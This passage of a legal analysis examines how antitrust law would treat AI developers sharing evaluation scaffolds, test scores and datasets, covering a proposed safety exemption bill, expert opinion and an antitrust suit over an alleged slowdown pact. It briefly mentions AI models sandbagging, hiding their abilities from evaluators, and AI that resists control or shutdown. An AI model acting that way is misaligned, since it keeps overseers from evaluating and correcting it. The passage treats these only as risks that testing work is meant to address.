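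An agreement to build an elicitation method together fits the definition of a research venture, so a court would apply the rule of reason. A plaintiff might argue that three companies that would have built competing scaffolds now build only one, and put less effort into it. The court would ask whether the members could still work on their own scaffolds and how many other good ones existed. METR's finding that commercial scaffolds did not clearly outperform its own would help the members, at least for programming tasks. The members could also argue that each of them would do less of this research alone, because much of it leaks to rivals. That argument would be much weaker if the contract forbade them to build anything similar by themselves.

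**What the members exchange.** A court would ask whether the engineers needed each kind of information, and whether a rival could use it to compete less hard:

| Information | Does the project need it? | What could a rival do with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold code, prompts and bug reports | Yes | Improve its own agent, which usually benefits customers |
| Scores of released models | Yes | Little that it couldn't do after testing the models itself |
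| Scores of unreleased models | Sometimes, if new models fail in new ways | Judge how urgently it needs to improve its own model |
| Launch dates and planned prices | No | Delay a launch or avoid a price cut |

Suppose B plans to cut its price in January because it expects A to release a stronger model. During a project meeting, an engineer from A mentions that the model has failed its tests and will not be released until June. B now has less reason to cut its price, and customers may pay more for five months. The exchange could harm competition even if the engineers never agreed to anything about prices.

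The unreleased models are the difficult part. If A's new model keeps crashing the scaffold, the group's engineers may need to know why, but they probably don't need the model's score or launch date. A could reproduce the fault on a released model, or describe the error without saying which model caused it. If neither works, an outside evaluator could run the test and send the group only the bug report. A plaintiff could cite any of these options as a less restrictive way to get the same benefit.

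OpenAI and Anthropic used only publicly released models when they tested each other's systems in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics sees this as a sign that competition law may constrain work on unreleased systems. That is plausible, but the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from each other.

If developers A, B and C refuse to share their scaffold with developer D, D might sue. Rivals generally don't have to let every competitor into a joint project, because companies would invest less if others could always claim the results. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that excluding a competitor from a buying group is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete.

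With 60% of sales, A, B and C might have market power. D's case would then depend heavily on its alternatives. If D could download a public scaffold that worked nearly as well, it would lose little. If customers were leaving D because its agent solved 50 tasks while the members' agents solved 70, and no other scaffold could make up the difference, its case would be much stronger.

The members could reduce the risk by licensing the scaffold to outsiders for a reasonable fee. They could also require a security check to protect their trade secrets and keep thieves from using the scaffold to attack real networks, but they would have to apply the same standard to everyone. If C had weaker security than D, the check would look like an excuse for keeping D out. A project run through the Frontier Model Forum would face the question of outside access from the start, since the Forum's members do not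 include SpaceXAI or any startups, according to Just Security.

**Whether it enters products.** If each member may build the scaffold into its coding agent, customers of all three get better agents. B may also catch up with A, which would probably benefit customers because closer rivals tend to compete harder. But if A must hand over every future improvement, it may stop investing in them. A court would look more favourably on a contract that covered only the jointly built scaffold and let each member keep its own later work.

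Suppose the members ban commercial use to keep the project strictly about safety. The ban separates the project more clearly from product development, but it also restricts competition, because the three companies have agreed not to offer their customers an improvement. Their wish to keep safety work separate would count for little under *Professional Engineers*. The ban might also fall outside the 1984 protections, because Congress excluded most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. The members might avoid this by making the ban a term in the licence for the scaffold, since licensing the venture's own inventions is one of the exceptions.

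The members could defend the ban as an ancillary restraint. Without it, A might refuse to contribute its best code because B could sell it the next day. There would then be no shared scaffold to put into any product, so the ban would not have deprived customers of anything. A plaintiff could reply that a one-year ban, or a fee for commercial use, would have been enough to persuade A. The members' defence would be stronger if they had considered those options before signing. A ban limited to the shared scaffold would also be far easier to defend than one that stopped members from putting similar ideas of their own into products.

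The permitted uses in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement leave out general product improvement, which raises a milder version of this issue. Customers lose almost nothing from this limit when firms share a list of jailbreaks, but they could lose much more if firms shared a scaffold.

Suppose A's next model solves 60 of the exercises. A's safety framework requires extra safeguards at 50, so A delays the release. B and C have similar thresholds and delay their models too. If each company decides alone, this is ordinary use of a test, although their regular meetings might lead a plaintiff to suspect a secret agreement. Written records of how each company decided would help answer that suspicion.

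The law would treat the three developers quite differently if they agreed that none would release a model scoring above 50 until all of them had better safeguards. That agreement would limit what they sold, and a court might call it illegal per se. The 1984 act would probably not prevent that ruling, because Congress excluded such restrictions on members' products from the act's protection. Even under the rule of reason, the members could not justify the delay just by showing that faster releases were dangerous. So they could share the scaffold that produced the score, but each would have to decide separately how to respond to it.

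### What competition lawyers say

In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust*, a survey of antitrust experts. The Chamber asked them how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

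Some respondents thought existing law was sufficient. One suggested that a standard-setting organisation could address safety concerns under current rules, and another preferred that the government regulate AI directly. Several wanted the agencies to answer companies' questions through business review letters or advisory opinions, the FTC's equivalent. One of them warned that industries had often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. At least one respondent was open to an exemption because they feared a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear rules.

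The sharpest disagreement was over *Professional Engineers*. The survey had suggested that existing law could already separate narrow safety cooperation from harmful agreements. One expert objected that this would encourage officials to weigh lost competition against safety, which the 1978 decision arguably forbids. If safety could justify a loss of competition, companies might soon offer other social goals as excuses. This is a serious problem for an agreement to slow down, but it matters much less for a shared scaffold, because a court could weigh better products against any lost competition without considering safety.

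The answers were anonymous, and the Chamber did not say how many people replied, so its claim about what most respondents thought is hard to assess. The question also concerned the kind of agreement that carries the greatest legal risk. An expert who worries about a coordinated delay might not object to a joint testing tool.

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, is more optimistic. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he writes that the argument about an antitrust waiver understates how much safety work the leading AI companies can already do together. In his view, several existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Notification reduces the damages that a private plaintiff can win but brings no official opinion. A scaffold project could also request a business review letter, which gives the Justice Department's opinion but, on its own,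 leaves private plaintiffs free to claim triple damages.

Other commentators put more weight on the fear of a lawsuit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear may deter companies from joint safety testing and sharing information even when the work is clearly beneficial. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead asked the agencies to state that they would judge safety research under the rule of reason. A second Lawfare article, in June, called a coordinated pause the collaboration most likely to raise antitrust concerns. The distinction between research and a pause matters here because a joint scaffold is much closer to research.

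Developers do seem to fear antitrust law. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. But it is hard to know how much of this caution is about the law. Just Security concedes that rivalry may also limit cooperation, and a company that doesn't want to share its best scaffold could use legal uncertainty as an excuse.

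No court, agency or competition lawyer appears to have addressed elicitation methods specifically. Few court decisions even directly consider how AI affects antitrust analysis, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The closest proposals concern broader work. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies for clearer guidance on research ventures and on coordinating safety tests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* called for safe harbours covering AI safety and cybersecurity. A scaffold that tests a model's hacking ability and also improves its programming belongs in several of these categories. If A, B and C asked for a business review letter, they could get the first official view on whether that overlap matters.

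## Whether a safety exemption would cover methods that improve products

If developers build a scaffold together for hacking tests and it also improves their coding agents, the improvement helps their case under ordinary competition law, because courts count a better product as a benefit. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill that would give companies another defence. To use it, companies would have to prove that they shared the scaffold for security reasons and almost no others, so the improvement to their products could count against them.

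### What the bill would protect

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two from each party, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July as S. 5105 and H.R. 9914. It would let companies exchange information and assistance about six kinds of risk without violating antitrust law:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea stealing, copying or weaponising AI in a way that significantly threatens national security
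- AI substantially helping someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- AI disrupting critical infrastructure, with serious consequences for security, health or safety
- AI making it much harder for the people responsible to evaluate it, control it or shut it down
- AI improving AI systems on its own, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above
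- unauthorised access to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights, that creates a substantial risk of one of those dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill's definition of "assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so it could cover a scaffold or a training set. The bill does not define "information", but a test score that bears on one of the six risks would naturally count as information. The permitted purposes include evaluating and testing a risk, which is what dangerous-capability evaluations are for.

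Several of the risks could cover elicitation. A scaffold for hacking tests concerns offensive cyber weapons. A training method that exposes sandbagging might fall under the fourth risk, because a model that hides its abilities is harder to evaluate. The fifth risk could even cover scaffolds for ordinary programming, since evaluators use programming tasks to judge whether a model could do AI research alone, but a company would still have to connect that ability to one of the other risks.

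The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company that is sued must raise it and prove that it applies. It would have to show that it probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. A company that receives information or assistance must also use it for such a purpose and have reasonable internal controls that limit other uses.

The sharing exemption does not cover price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The exclusions for cost information and boycotts could affect elicitation work. Evaluators often report what a test cost, as AISI did for the Astra models' attacks on its simulated network. The drafters presumably meant what companies charge and pay in the market, but a cautious lawyer might tell engineers to exchange token counts instead of dollar figures. If a group refused to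 share its scaffold with a smaller rival, the rival could argue that the refusal was a boycott.

Companies would not have to tell the government before sharing a scaffold. The bill would require them to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand only if they agreed to delay or limit AI, for instance by postponing a release. The sponsors' one-page summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, says companies must give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill's text is narrower.

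### When a purpose counts as exclusive

Under the bill, an action still has an "exclusive" purpose even if an insubstantial part of it is for something else. Suppose developers A and B spend 50 engineer-months on a scaffold for hacking tests. If two of those months go into a feature that only customers need, a court might well find that 4% insubstantial. If 20 months do, the defence would probably fail. The bill gives no percentage, so the companies could not be sure where the limit was.

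Most work on a scaffold is harder to divide because the same feature helps both the test and the product. The bill's definition concerns an action's purpose rather than its effects. A and B could therefore argue that they improved the scaffold's memory because the hacking test needed it, even if they knew it would also help a coding agent. That argument would be much weaker if their project plan included a date for adding the memory to the agent.

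Latta had offered a similar text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), in June as an amendment to a larger bill. The amendment also requires companies to prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose, but it measures exclusivity differently.

| | Latta's amendment (June) | The bill (July) |
|---|---|---|
| What must be almost entirely for security? | The use of the information or assistance | The action, such as sending a scaffold |
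| Who must receive notice of an agreed delay? | The Justice Department and the FTC | The Justice Department |
| How could officials overcome the defence? | By determining that the companies lack good faith or are unreasonably harming competition | By showing a court that the conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall, which would allow an order to stop it |

The difference in the first row could decide whether sharing a scaffold is protected. Suppose A sends B a scaffold purely for hacking tests. B's safety team runs it 5,000 times in a year, but B also builds it into a coding agent, which runs it five million times. Counted by runs, 99.9% of the use is commercial, so the exchange would fail the amendment's test. A might lose its protection along with B, although A could reply that the amendment requires each company to prove only the purpose of its own actions. Under the bill,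 A would have a much better defence, because it sent the scaffold for security.

The amendment does not specify how to measure use. If a court counted teams instead of runs, half the use would be for security, but the half for other purposes would still be far more than an insubstantial part.

Under both texts, the internal controls of a company that receives a method must "limit the extent" of other uses, but need not prevent them altogether. So B might keep its defence if one engineer broke clear rules by copying part of the scaffold into a product. But if B's managers had approved the copying, B would struggle to show that it had reasonable controls or that it had accepted the scaffold only for security.

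### A score, a description, code and a dataset

The bill would treat a company's use of shared material in a product differently depending on why the company used it. Mitigating a covered risk is a permitted purpose, and developers often do that by changing the product. Here A sends B four things from its hacking tests, in the order of disclosure from score to code and training data:

| What A sends | How the bill would classify it | Product use that would endanger B's defence | Product use that would probably be safe |
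|---|---|---|---|
| The score of A's unreleased model | Information | Telling B's pricing team how strong A's next model is | Deciding whether B's next model needs stronger safeguards |
| A description of the technique: a second copy of the model diagnoses each failed command | Information | Building the same idea into B's coding agent | Checking whether customers could use the idea to misuse the agent |
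| The scaffold's code | Assistance, as software | Running it inside the coding agent | Testing the agent for hacking ability before release |
| 300 solved hacking exercises for fine-tuning | Assistance, as data | Training the agent to be a better programmer | Training the agent to refuse hacking requests |

All four could qualify when A sends them, if both companies want them for safety tests. But B could prove more easily for some than for others that it had later used them only for that purpose.

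The score gives B's engineers nothing to copy. But exchanging scores for unreleased models is risky under ordinary competition law, so the bill would probably add more protection for sharing scores than for sharing code. B would have to keep the score from the people who set prices and release dates, which is difficult in a small company where the same executives oversee safety and sales.

A description is the hardest of the four to control. An engineer who has read about the second copy cannot forget it after moving to the product team, and B might have thought of the idea on its own. B could limit who reads the description and keep dated records of its own ideas, which would help show that a similar feature in its agent came from B's own work.

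Code is easier to trace, because a company can record who opened a file and compare it with the code in its products. A dataset is easy to trace until someone trains on it. The product model may then keep the improvement permanently, because nobody can delete it like a file. B could reduce this risk by training only a separate model that it never releases, which evaluators often do anyway.

### Falling back on ordinary law

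A company that failed to prove the defence would not automatically have broken the law. A plaintiff would still have to show under the usual rules that the exchange harmed competition, and B could argue that its better coding agent benefits customers.

B could plead both defences, but arguing one could weaken the other. To use the exemption, B would say that it took the scaffold only to measure hacking ability. If that failed, B would argue that customers benefited from the scaffold in its product, and the plaintiff would ask when B first planned to put it there. Developers who expect to sell an improvement might therefore do better to rely on ordinary law from the start, perhaps with the limit on damages that Congress already offers to joint research projects that notify the government.

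A contract that banned all commercial use of the scaffold would fit the exemption better, but a court might see the ban as an agreement to limit the use or development of AI. The bill would protect such an agreement only if the members had notified the Justice Department beforehand and their exclusive purpose was to reduce covered risks. A might want the ban mainly to stop B from catching up, which is a commercial purpose. Separate internal controls at each company would be safer, because the bill requires them of anyone who receives a method.

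### The case for the bill

Schnabel and Crane, who helped the sponsors with the bill, argue for it in Just Security. They say company lawyers can't approve urgent calls between researchers fast enough because the law depends so much on the facts of each case. They would welcome guidance from the federal agencies but don't think it would be enough.

Schnabel and Crane's main precedent is cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress created an antitrust exemption for such sharing. Schnabel and Crane concede that this law may not have changed much about what was legal, but they believe it made the rules far clearer. A March article in Lawfare had also suggested copying the cybersecurity exemption.

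The precedent fits some exchanges about AI better than others. A warning that an internet address belongs to an attacker has almost no use except defence, so its purpose is rarely in doubt. The same is true of most jailbreaks. A scaffold that keeps an agent working for two days has obvious commercial uses, and the bill would leave companies much less certain whether the exemption covers sharing it.

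The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) concentrates on distillation by foreign companies rather than elicitation, although the sponsors' one-page summary also mentions collaboration on testing. Google was the only leading AI developer among the endorsers named in the announcement. The others included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats. Google's John Connell welcomed the chance to work with others on "much-needed standards and benchmarks". That work could include shared hacking exercises, but his statement does not commit Google to sharing the methods that produce the best scores.

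### Objections and the wider request for a waiver

The harshest criticism has been about a broader proposal than sharing test methods. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development. According to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, he thought the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

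The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want protection from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity, questioning why companies that ask for more safety regulation also want exemptions to agree on limits to development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer a way to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead.

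These objections are also relevant to the bill, because one of its two exemptions would protect agreements to delay or limit AI. The companies would have to name a specific risk and describe the restriction in an advance notice, so the exemption is narrower than a general permission to slow down. But the Justice Department would keep the notice confidential, so customers might never learn why a product was late.

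The objections apply less to the exemption for exchanging information and assistance. Two developers that share a hacking test don't have to slow anything down, and each can still release its model when it likes. The accusation that leading companies are protecting their lead from competitors would be partly justified if they exchanged their best scaffolds and used the improvements to pull further ahead. The limits on commercial use and the exclusion of boycotts partly address this concern.

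Another objection is that Congress may write rules that soon become outdated. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey preferred guidance because agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a law. But easy withdrawal can also leave companies without guidance, as it did in 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration without replacing them. A legal definition of elicitation would be at real risk of becoming outdated, because a method that only evaluators use one year may be a standard product feature the next.

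Companies may not need an exemption from Congress. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that state governments can authorise AI companies to coordinate on safety without violating federal antitrust law. Under a doctrine that dates from 1943, federal antitrust law does not forbid private conduct that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. If companies shared a scaffold, a state official might supervise them by approving what they exchange and checking how they use it. Few state agencies are likely to have staff who could judge whether a scaffold was meant for safety work or for improving products.

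### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California over an alleged agreement to slow down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as users in Florida and California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country and are asking for triple damages and an order against the alleged agreement.

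The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have made them, so subscribers will get less for their money. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' approving replies as acceptance. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver showed that he knew the conduct was legally risky, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman showed intent by saying that the company need not wait for an exemption.

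The plaintiffs object that rival companies settled how to handle safety concerns among themselves. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake, and according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The case has at least two weaknesses. An executive who praises a rival's essay has not necessarily promised to do anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, beyond similar behaviour by competitors. The plaintiffs also sued six days after the essay appeared, which left little time for anyone's subscription to get worse. They might overcome the second problem by focusing on their request for an order to stop future harm, but they would still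 need better evidence of an agreement. The case is at an early stage, and no judge appears to have ruled on it.

The lawsuit is about the pace of improvement, not joint evaluation work, but that work could still come up as evidence. The complaint cites Chris Lehane's remarks about OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could ask for records of that work, including any test scores or methods the companies exchanged.

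The bill would not have prevented such a lawsuit. The plaintiffs sued eight weeks after its introduction, when Congress had not passed it. In November, antitrust experts were still debating whether companies needed any exemption. Even if the bill had been law, its exemption for agreed delays would not have covered the alleged pact, because a public essay would not have counted as advance notice to the Justice Department. A company that had only exchanged hacking tests would have had a much better defence, but would still have had to prove its purpose. That would have been easier if its engineers had discussed the tests in separate meetings from any executives discussing a slowdown, and had kept separate records.
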